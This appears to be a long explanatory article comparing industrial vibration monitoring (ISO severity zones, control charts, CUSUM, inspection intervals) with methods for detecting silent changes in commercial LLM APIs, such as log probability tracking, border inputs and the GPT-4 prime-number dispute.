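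Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a monitoring method. Their probe is the single letter "x", and they request only one token in reply. Such a short prompt works because fine-tuning (further training) and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which affects its responses even to unrelated prompts. The longest prompt they tried, 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

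Log probabilities are not perfectly steady even when nothing has changed. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix affects the rounding of the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the probe repeatedly in each of two periods and average the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they fill the gap with the lowest value in that list. They then calculate

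S = the average, over all tokens seen, of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

Suppose three tokens have mean log probabilities of −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.46, −1.41 and −3.15 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so their mean, S, is 0.10.

A permutation test shows whether an S of 0.10 is more than noise. The researchers pool the replies from both periods, split the pool at random into two equal groups, calculate S again, and repeat this many times. If the model hasn't changed, grouping the replies by date is no different from grouping them at random, and many of the random splits should give an S of 0.10 or more. If only 4 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.004 and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

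### The TinyChange benchmark

To find the smallest change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, with 58 altered variants of each of five open-weight models. Some variants had between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning. Others had LoRA fine-tuning, which uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. In the rest, the researchers deleted some weights or added random noise to the weights.

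Case Western Reserve University had done much the same for bearings. Its *Bearing Data Center* provides vibration recordings from a motor whose bearings had artificial pits 0.007 to 0.040 inches across. In both cases, the experimenters knew exactly what the fault was and how large it was. However, machined pits and deliberately altered models differ somewhat from faults that arise in service.

The table compares log probability tracking with the Gao test and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a common test of models' knowledge. AUC is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one produces a higher score than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

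| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly probes for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The benchmark tests used ten replies per prompt from each version of the model, so at this rate a customer would need ten hours after a change to collect as many.

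The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, since the confidence intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap considerably. Log probability tracking has a larger advantage when the changes are small. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with only one weight in 1,024 deleted, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 deleted to reach the same score and the Gao test needed half. None of the methods was good at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

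### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the probe every hour to 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers. The monitoring lasted more than four months, though they did not follow every endpoint for the whole period. In 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven companies, which mostly host open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that an endpoint will keep serving them in the same way. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so they may not be separate events.

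No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the method missed.

The field study was much less sensitive than the benchmark and probably missed many small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The study's 37 cases were therefore mostly large shifts in the response to "x", whatever caused them.

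Customers also depend on providers for the data. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token probes there, but they still worked through OpenAI directly.

### Detecting changes from the text alone

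In February 2026, a partly overlapping team published a method that needs no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely reply.

The method depends on temperature, a setting T that controls how random a model's choices are. A token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and an update then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability moves from 50 to 50.25 percent, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update moves it from 50 to 99.995 percent.

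If one token is already well ahead, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. The model outputs that token every time, before and after a small update, so the customer can't detect the update. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change goes to zero for ordinary prompts. They also proved that for border inputs it goes to infinity for almost any kind of change.

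Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round numbers, and rounding errors on busy servers can push a near tie either way. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and kept any that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 102 of 131 endpoints. A border input for one model is rarely useful for another, so customers have to search again for each model they monitor.

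They then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs. To check for a change, they send each input three more times and compare the new replies with the recorded ones. One input is not enough, because an input with two equally likely replies gives the same reply three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five inputs would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001).

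On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The Gao test, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost. The method costs more than the $0.14 a year for log probabilities because it makes 15 requests an hour instead of one, though each request costs about the same.

The team also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. Two more changes, at other providers, may be related to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The confirmed case shows that the method can detect a real replacement, but a swap this large is an easy test,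 and the other seven changes have no confirmed explanation.

### Which part has changed

The machine and model methods both repeat a measurement that takes few resources under fixed conditions, and use averages or repetition to overcome noise. Both also measure where a small fault has a large effect. Engineers often choose a frequency band in which the machine's natural resonance amplifies the impacts, much as a border input amplifies a small difference between scores.

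That sensitivity makes severity harder to judge. Resonance can make a minor bearing fault look serious, and a border input can start giving only one answer whether the provider has slightly adjusted the weights or replaced the model.

The parallel doesn't extend to identifying which part has changed. A vibration of 107 hertz points to the outer race because the number and size of the balls determine how often they cross it. No similar formula links a new system prompt to one pattern of log probabilities and a new type of chip to another. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to tell such causes apart. In this respect S is closer to an overall vibration level than to a spectrum, so finding the cause of a change requires other evidence.

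A shifted log probability also can't show whether users are better or worse off, or whether they would notice the change. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, their distance measure explained only 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large distance but almost equally low accuracy, because one endpoint wrote incorrect programs and the other produced gibberish. A large distance is a good reason to look more closely at an endpoint, but it is a poor estimate of how much the endpoint's accuracy has changed.

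Probes aimed at particular behavior can be more informative. *AgentProv* (2026) gives agents fixed tasks and compares how often they choose each available tool. If an agent used to search the web in 80 of 100 trials and now does so in 60, the customer knows which behavior changed, but not why. A one-token probe could miss this change, as well as a setting that makes long answers end sooner. But a customer would need a separate set of probes for each behavior that matters.

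Unlike a bearing, a provider can also interfere with a probe. It could recognize the one-letter requests and send them to an old copy of the model while other requests go to the new one. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because other inconsistencies could expose it and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A customer could make this harder by varying the probes, but would then have to keep a separate record for each.

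Chauvin and colleagues recommend using the cheap probe often and investigating more thoroughly after an alert. By their figures, a customer could send "x" every hour for $0.14 a year. Only when something seemed to have changed would the customer ask the 100 algebra questions ten times over, for about $0.38. The customer would also need a baseline for the algebra questions, recorded before the change.

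## Setting baselines and alarm limits

After recording a baseline, a customer must decide how far a later reading can move from it before someone investigates. Maintenance engineers use absolute limits, which apply to every machine of a given type, and relative limits, which depend on how a particular machine vibrated when it was healthy.

### Vibration severity zones

ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2026), the general part of the ISO 20816 series, bases the evaluation of vibration on its magnitude and change. ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (1995) defines four zones for judging magnitude. New machines normally fall in zone A, and machines in zone B can run without restriction. A machine in zone C can run for a limited time, until there is a good opportunity to repair it. Vibration in zone D is usually severe enough to cause damage.

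The boundaries depend on the machine. NASA reproduces the 1995 limits in millimeters per second, as root mean square values (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values).

| Machine | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C | Zone D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 kW | Up to 0.71 | Up to 1.8 | Up to 4.5 | Above 4.5 |
| 15 to 75 kW | Up to 1.12 | Up to 2.8 | Up to 7.1 | Above 7.1 |
| Large, on a rigid foundation | Up to 1.8 | Up to 4.5 | Up to 11.2 | Above 11.2 |
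| Large, on a flexible foundation | Up to 2.8 | Up to 7.1 | Up to 18 | Above 18 |

The example pump's vibration started at 0.10 inches per second (2.5 mm/s) and later reached 0.14 (3.6 mm/s). If its motor is rated at 30 kW, that increase moved the pump from zone B to zone C. With a 10 kW motor, the pump would have been in zone C from its first day.

Newer limits for industrial machines vary just as much. *Vibration assessment*, from the automation company Beckhoff, puts a medium-sized machine on a rigid base in zone D at 5 mm/s, but a large machine on a flexible base in zone B at the same level. According to Fabrico, a maintenance software company, ISO 20816 kept these boundaries.

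The limits come from experience rather than a theory of how machines fail. For gas turbines, ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2009) traces them to earlier standards, a survey and feedback from its committee's experts. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines for AI, but they had no such collection of limits to consult.

An organization can still set an absolute limit for a particular use. A hospital might require a screening model to find at least 90 percent of cancers, whatever the model scored when it was new.

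### Limits based on a machine's own history

ISO recommends setting the alarm at the machine's own baseline plus a proportion of zone B's upper limit. Sensemore, which sells vibration monitoring, treats a change of more than 25 percent of that limit as significant. For the 30 kW pump, that is 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 mm/s, which puts the alarm at about 3.2 mm/s, or 0.128 inches per second.

This is almost the same as the pump's earlier alarm at three standard deviations, 0.13, but only by coincidence. ISO's margin reflects how much vibration machines of that class tolerate, while the earlier alarm's margin reflects how much this pump's readings scatter. If the readings scattered half as much, the ISO alarm would stay the same, but the earlier alarm would drop to 0.115, and an engineer might investigate a change too small to matter.

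A large fall in vibration also calls for an investigation, because it can be a sign of damage. ISO treats trips differently from alarms. A trip is the level at which operators should reduce the vibration immediately or shut the machine down. The trip level depends on what the machine's design can withstand, so similar machines usually share the same one even if their baselines differ.

Individual limits are also common in research. The simplest detector in *ECNN* (2025), a study of industrial pumps, averages each pump's normal vibration in three directions and measures how far new readings are from that average. Each pump's threshold comes from its own normal readings.

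AI monitoring needs relative limits, which can show that a model has changed, and absolute limits, which can show whether it is good enough for its job.

### Readings at the same speed and load

ISO requires engineers to compare readings only under roughly the same operating conditions. *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (2019) explains that vibration rises with extra load or at a resonance frequency and falls at lower speeds. When new equipment fails its vibration check, NASA has the contractor repeat the test with the motor alone, then with the motor connected to the machine without a load, and then under load. The contractor runs each test both cold and hot.

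Suppose the healthy pump vibrates at an average of 0.10 inches per second under full load and 0.07 under half load, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at both loads. A reading of 0.11 is normal at full load but four standard deviations above average at half load. An engineer who used only the full-load baseline would miss the abnormal half-load reading.

The engineer can keep a separate baseline for each range of loads, or fit a line through the healthy readings:

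expected vibration = 0.04 + 0.06 × load

Here a load of 1 means full load. The engineer then monitors the difference between the measured and expected vibration, which is 0.01 for the full-load reading and 0.04 for the half-load reading.

### Changes in users and tasks

The closest equivalent for an AI model is its mix of users and tasks. Suppose a support assistant correctly answers 95 percent of billing questions and 70 percent of technical ones. If 80 percent of questions are about billing, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. If the share of billing questions falls to 40 percent after a product launch, overall accuracy drops to 80 percent, even though the assistant is as accurate as before on each type of question.

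A change in the mix can also hide a real decline. If accuracy on technical questions falls to 50 percent while billing's share grows to 95 percent, overall accuracy rises to about 93 percent. The operator can correct for this by always weighting accuracy by the original 80:20 mix. The result is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent, which shows the decline.

This adjustment works only for differences the operator has thought to record. For example, technical questions might become harder without becoming more common. Comparing the model with a newly trained one, as in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, solves part of this problem.

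Fixed probes avoid the problem altogether, as running a machine at a standard speed does. But they don't cover tasks that users have recently started bringing to the model.

Engineers can also compare a machine with similar machines in a fleet. This comparison is less useful for copies of one AI model at one provider, since a faulty update affects every copy and so none looks unusual. Comparing the same open-weight model across several providers makes more sense.

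### Control charts

A control chart plots readings in order of time, with limits calculated from the baseline:

upper limit = μ + 3σ

lower limit = μ − 3σ

Here μ is the average of the healthy readings and σ is their standard deviation. If each point on the chart is the average of n independent readings, σ/√n replaces σ. Averaging the pump's readings in groups of four would narrow its limits from 0.07 and 0.13 to 0.085 and 0.115.

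If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 will fall more than three standard deviations (three sigma) from the mean by chance. An engineer who measures one pump once a month can expect a false alarm about every 31 years, so three sigma is a sensible limit for that pump.

### False alarms from hourly checks

A customer who probes an endpoint every hour takes 8,760 readings a year. With the same limits, that gives

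8,760 × 0.0027 ≈ 24 false alarms a year

Monitoring 189 endpoints, the number used in the log probability field study, would produce about 4,500 false alarms a year, or 12 a day. That study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If all of these were real, there would be about 163 real changes a year, and even if the monitor caught every one, about 27 of every 28 alarms would be false.

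The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed readings and an accurate baseline, and real monitoring may well produce more false alarms. If the baseline understates the true scatter by a sixth, the limits are really at 2.5 standard deviations, and false alarms per endpoint rise from 24 to 109 a year. This can easily happen when neighboring readings resemble each other, since a baseline recorded over one afternoon won't include the variation between weekdays and weekends.

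One remedy is to raise the limit. At five standard deviations, normally distributed readings would cause about one false alarm a year across all 189 endpoints. The field study's limit of 12 is far higher than such readings would need, so it presumably allows for endpoints whose readings vary more than a normal distribution predicts.

A second test is often better than strict limits, which miss small changes. If the customer acts only when two hourly readings in a row are outside the three-sigma limits, the expected number of false alarms drops from about 4,500 to 12. A change of three standard deviations then takes six hours to confirm on average, instead of two. However, the two readings must be independent, and a busy server that distorts one may distort the next in the same way. A different kind of test, such as a set of algebra questions, is less likely to repeat the error.

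### CUSUM

A control chart judges each point separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead. The engineer first converts each reading x into standard deviations from the baseline, z = (x − μ)/σ, and then updates two sums:

high sum = max(0, previous high sum + z − k)

low sum = max(0, previous low sum − z − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the alarm goes off when either exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up. Engineers usually set k to half the change they want to detect. To detect a change of one standard deviation, they use k = 0.5, often with h = 5.

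Six monthly readings from a pump with the same baseline of 0.10 might look like this:

| Month | Reading (in/s) | z | High sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the sixth month, although no reading reached even the alert level of 0.12.

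With these settings, hourly checks of an unchanged endpoint would cause about 19 false alarms a year. Raising h to 13 cuts the total to about one a year across all 189 endpoints, and the chart still detects a lasting change of one standard deviation in about 26 hours. A five-sigma limit with a similar number of false alarms would take about three and a half years on average to detect the same change. For a step change of ten standard deviations, the five-sigma limit is faster because it triggers on the first reading.

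A CUSUM also adds up any error in the baseline. If the recorded average is 0.6 standard deviations too low, the high sum keeps growing and triggers an alarm within days, though nothing has changed. A CUSUM therefore needs a longer and more carefully measured baseline than a simple limit does.

### Measuring changes in the inputs

Control charts need a number to plot, and for a model in use the easiest numbers to get describe its inputs. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure of data drift, divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's share with its share in the baseline:

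PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that when a hospital tested its model, 50 percent of its patients were under 65, 30 percent were 65 to 79, and 20 percent were 80 or older. The shares are now 40, 30 and 30 percent. The population stability index (PSI) is (−0.10 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.5) ≈ 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a minor shift and one above 0.25 is a large shift.

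The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In this example, the share of patients under 65 fell from 50 percent to 40 percent, a gap of 0.10. With 100 patients in each sample, a gap has to exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 10,000 in each, 0.02 is enough. A busy hospital could therefore get alarms about differences too small to affect anyone's care.

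Neither measure reflects the model's accuracy on each group. If the model is equally accurate at every age, even a huge shift in age leaves its overall accuracy unchanged. The tests also assume that the readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, found that this assumption did not hold for the factory data studied and proposed adjusting the reference data before each comparison.

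### Waiting for correct answers

Measuring accuracy directly requires labels, the correct answers to check the model's output against, and these may arrive too late to be much use. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for a year, the full set of labels isn't available until a year has passed, and by then the hospital may have changed the treatment.

Early labels can also be unrepresentative. When a model predicts death within a year, a death in the first week is known at once but survival takes the whole year to confirm, so the first labels contain too many deaths. A bank learns whether applicants would repay a loan only if it lends them the money. A correct warning can look like a mistake if doctors act on it and the patient recovers. Delayed labels are useful when they are correct, come from a representative sample and arrive before conditions change again.

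Each check also needs enough labeled cases. If a model is 90 percent accurate, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy over 400 cases is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 1.5 percentage points. An alarm limit three standard deviations below that accuracy would be 85.5 percent, and a real drop to 87 percent would usually go undetected. Raising the limit to 87 percent while keeping it three standard deviations below takes 900 labeled cases per check.

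### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy before the labels arrive. One reweights old results to match the new inputs. Suppose the hospital's model was originally right for 90 percent of patients under 65, 85 percent of those aged 65 to 79, and 70 percent of the oldest group. With the original mix of ages, its overall accuracy was 84.5 percent. With the new mix, the estimate is

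0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.3 × 70 = 82.5 percent

The model's accuracy has probably fallen by two percentage points because of a shift that counts as minor on the PSI. This estimate assumes that accuracy within each group has not changed and that the baseline includes every kind of patient the hospital now sees. If the hospital tested the model only on adults, the estimate cannot cover children.

Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives its chosen answers to four cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its expected accuracy is their average, 75 percent. This assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and that it remains so when the data change. The method is harder to apply to text because a language model's probability for the next word is not the probability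 that its whole answer is correct.

Both methods fail under concept drift. The forging algorithm's confidence, for example, would have stayed the same after the raw material changed. No label-free method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. If two situations produce identical inputs and outputs, any estimate based only on those must be the same for both, even if the model is right in one and wrong in the other.

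### Whether drift alarms mean lost accuracy

Jourdan tested drift detection in three manufacturing cases, using "concept drift" broadly for any change that the training data doesn't capture. In the first, a model that assessed milling tool wear became less accurate when operating conditions changed, and the drift detector reliably detected those changes. In the second, it also detected the aging of a milling machine's parts between experiments.

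The third case was a sieve on a company's pigment production line. The data varied so much between batches that Jourdan chose not to test for changes in distribution, and instead combined what the thesis calls passive drift detection with automatic retraining. A detector that treats every new batch as drift would be of little use to the operators.

The two successes show that drift tests can find changes known to be present, but not how often an alarm in ordinary service would mean lost accuracy. Vela and colleagues' weather models give a reason for doubt. The neural network and the linear regression shared the same data, but only the neural network lost accuracy, so an alarm based on that data would have been wrong about the linear regression.

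A drift alarm is a good reason to label recent cases, particularly from groups whose share has grown, but it is not enough by itself to justify retraining.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A 2023 dispute shows how much the choice of test can affect whether a model appears to be getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 did much worse on this task in June than in March, and many people took this as proof that the model was deteriorating.

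Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime," while the June version almost always answered "composite." GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. They argued that neither version of GPT-4 could really do the task, and that a change in its usual answer had been misread as a loss of ability.

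Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, so testing only primes did not fully explain the decline. But the June version's answers fit the objection well. It got 99.8 percent of the composites right and only 2.4 percent of the primes, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made only of composites.

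The March score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could identify primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 percent of these are even or end in 5. A program that checked only the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84 percent, the same as GPT-4. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4 used this shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts, and the March version did badly on the numbers that remained.

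Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March version's answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound. In one, GPT-4 listed all the primes that might divide 19,997 and then stated that none did. Narayanan and Kapoor regard an answer like this as a pretense because it contains no divisions, though they admit that what counts as pretense is unclear.

Both sides agree that the model's behavior changed. In June, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the two versions' scores were much closer, at 59.6 and 51.0 percent. Most of the decline therefore came with the loss of the reasoning steps.

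GPT-4 also got worse at a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent, and its answers again stopped including the intermediate steps. GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks.

The evidence supports a large change in behavior. It does not establish a loss of underlying ability, because that would require showing that no reasonable prompt could restore the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the difference may not matter much to users, whose prompts stop working either way. GPT-4 also became better at questions that require combining several facts, and more reluctant to answer sensitive ones. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say whether such models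 are getting better or worse in general.

### A baseline for a general-purpose model

A pump has a required flow rate, but no single quantity defines the health of a model that writes code, answers medical questions and plans trips. Each organization has to base the model's baseline on its own uses, with a separate score for each important task, because a single average could hide the loss of one ability when another improves.

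Each task needs questions with a balanced mix of correct answers, including hard cases that shortcuts can't solve. The baseline should record the kinds of mistakes as well as the score. In the prime-number test, the share of "composite" answers would have immediately shown that the model's usual answer had changed. The baseline should also record answer length, refusals, formatting and how well the model follows instructions, because a change in any of these can break a program that depends on the model.

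The organization should repeat the tests at different hours and on different days to learn how much the scores normally vary, and record the mix of users and tasks at the time. It should also keep the full answers, not only the scores. Chen and colleagues published theirs, which let Narayanan and Kapoor notice the missing divisions. If another AI model grades the answers, that model must stay fixed too, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the model under test.

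More measurements mean more false alarms. Twenty scores checked daily against three-sigma limits would produce about 20 false alarms a year, so the organization should watch the few most important scores most closely and confirm alarms on the others with a second test.

The operator should keep the original baseline for as long as the original standard still applies. If a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month and the operator compares it only with the previous month, no single step looks serious, but after a year the model has lost six points. The operator needs the original baseline to find slow changes like this, although comparing with recent results works well for sudden ones. After a deliberate update, as after a machine repair, the operator records a new baseline, but only once the updated model is within the absolute limits for its job.

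## How often to inspect

Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops asked how often an AI system should be monitored. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Maintenance engineers decide how often to inspect a machine by working out how much warning its faults give.

### The P-F interval

The P-F interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault (P) and loss of function (F). At least one inspection has to fall within this interval to catch the fault before the machine loses function. The example pump's vibration reaches the alert level at 0.12 inches per second and becomes unacceptable at 0.20. If it rises by 0.015 a month, the P-F interval is (0.20 − 0.12) ÷ 0.015 ≈ 5.3 months.

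A common rule is to inspect at half the P-F interval. Reliable Plant's *How to Set Frequencies for Preventive Maintenance Inspections* recommends a check every seven days for a fault that takes 14 days to cause a breakdown. A check every 14 days would also catch the fault before the breakdown, but perhaps only on the last day, too late to order the part. Weekly checks would catch it with at least seven days left for the repair.

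The shorter interval also gives the inspector a second chance to find a fault. Suppose every fault has a P-F interval of six months, and each inspection has a 10 percent chance of missing a fault that is present.

| Time between inspections | Inspections during the P-F interval | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (half the interval) | 2 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| 6 months (the full interval) | 1 | 10% |
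| 12 months (twice the interval) | 1 for half the faults, none for the rest | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55% |

For failures that threaten safety or the environment, the US Naval Air Systems Command instead starts from an acceptable chance of missing a fault. According to Reliabilityweb, the command's manual divides the P-F interval by the number of inspections needed to stay within that limit. In this example, missing no more than one fault in 1,000 requires three inspections (0.1³ = 0.001), or one every two months.

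These calculations treat misses as random and independent. But if the inspector misses a fault because the sensor is in the wrong place, the next inspection will probably miss it too.

Engineers often don't know the P-F interval of a new machine. In that case, NASA recommends taking at least three readings before the expected failure, enough to establish a trend and confirm it. For bearings, engineers can schedule these readings before the B10 life, the age by which 10 percent of bearings fail. For more critical equipment, NASA uses the age by which 2 percent fail.

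The interval then changes with the readings. After an alert, NASA's guide recommends shortening it to between a third and a quarter of its previous length, so a machine measured quarterly would be measured every three or four weeks. If the vibration stabilizes, the engineer can lengthen the interval again. Industry usually takes measurements every two weeks or every month, a practice NASA attributes to poor information and considers often excessive.

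### When the warning time varies

Real faults don't all give six months' warning. In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wang defines the delay time as the time from when an inspection could first have found a defect to the resulting failure, and treats it as random. The delay time also depends on who is looking. If a car's exhaust bracket slowly corrodes through, the driver gets virtually no warning before the exhaust drops, but a mechanic under the car might have seen the corrosion weeks or months earlier.

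This variation can make the half-interval rule unreliable. Suppose half of all faults give two months' warning and the other half give ten. The average is still six months, so an engineer following the rule inspects every three. A third of the two-month warnings start and end between inspections, and the engineer overlooks a tenth of the rest, so about 40 percent of the two-month faults go undetected. The engineer finds almost all the ten-month faults, but still misses about 20 percent of faults overall, compared with 1 percent if every fault gave six months' warning.

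The delay-time model takes the whole range of warning times into account. Let λ be the average number of defects that arise per day and τ the number of days between inspections. A defect that arises t days before the next inspection causes a failure first if its delay time is shorter than t, and F(t) is the probability of that. If inspections find every defect, the expected number of failures between two inspections is

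N = λ × ∫₀^τ F(t) dt

Each failure stops the plant for a time d_f and each inspection stops it for a time d_s. The share of time lost is then

D = (d_f × N + d_s) ÷ (τ + d_s)

Inspecting more often adds downtime for inspections but lets fewer defects turn into failures. The best interval minimizes D. To minimize cost instead of downtime, the engineer replaces d_f and d_s in the numerator with the costs of a failure and an inspection.

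Wang also extends the model to inspections that miss some defects, because the assumption of perfect inspection did not hold in the case studies. In Wang's example, two defects a day arise in a large plant, with delay times averaging about 33 days. Every failure and every inspection costs 30 minutes, and an inspection finds 70 percent of the defects present. Wang's equations give these results:

| Days between inspections | Minutes lost per day |
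|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 14.2 |
| 14 | 19.4 |
| 28 | 28.4 |

With no inspections, the plant would lose 60 minutes a day. Wang concludes that weekly inspection is best. Inspecting every five days is slightly better by the same equations, but the difference is less than a minute a day, and a weekly routine is easier to keep. An engineer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the delay times to choose a reasonable interval.

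### Gradual declines in accuracy

A model that slowly loses accuracy has a P-F interval too. Suppose a hospital's model starts at 90 percent accuracy, loses half a percentage point a month, and becomes unacceptable below 82.5 percent. The hospital checks 900 labeled cases at a time and sets an alarm for any result below 87 percent. After nine months, the model's true accuracy has fallen to 85.5 percent, and a check has about a 90 percent chance of setting off the alarm. The model reaches the 82.5 percent limit six months later, so the P-F interval is six months and the hospital should check every three.

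Late labels shorten this time. If the correct answers take four months to arrive, the hospital has only two months to act on a warning and should check every month. If they take a year, the evidence that accuracy has reached 85.5 percent arrives six months after the model became unacceptable. More frequent checks can't make up for that delay, so the hospital would need an earlier sign of trouble, such as an estimate of accuracy that doesn't depend on labels.

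Each check also needs its own 900 cases. A hospital that collects 300 labeled cases a month can make an independent check only every three months, even if the P-F interval calls for more frequent ones. It could instead use a CUSUM, which updates a running total as each case arrives.

### Step changes give no warning

When a provider replaces a model overnight, P and F are the same moment. The P-F interval is zero, so the rule of inspecting at half that interval gives no usable answer.

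In the delay-time model, if every defect causes a failure immediately, F(t) is always 1 and N = λτ. The plant in Wang's example would then lose about 64 minutes a day with weekly inspections and 60 with none, so the best policy would be never to inspect. This is correct if operators notice every failure at once and repair it, as the model assumes, because each inspection takes half an hour and can't prevent a failure.

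A changed AI model is different because it keeps answering questions. Nobody will start to fix the change until someone notices it, so a test is useful for finding a failure that has already happened.

### Testing for hidden failures

Maintenance engineers have a separate method for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure*, study protection systems such as defibrillators, airbags, fire alarms and London's Thames flood barrier. These stand idle until an emergency, so crews test them regularly to find out whether they would still work. Their main example is an emergency valve in a pipeline that carries a dangerous product. To test it, a crew shuts the valve and measures how much still flows through. A good valve might leak less than 0.1 percent of the normal flow and a failed one more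 than 2 percent.

The simplest model of such failures assumes that they occur at a constant rate λ and that a perfect test every τ finds them. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval. Multiplying this by the number of failures per year gives

share of time with an unnoticed failure ≈ λτ/2

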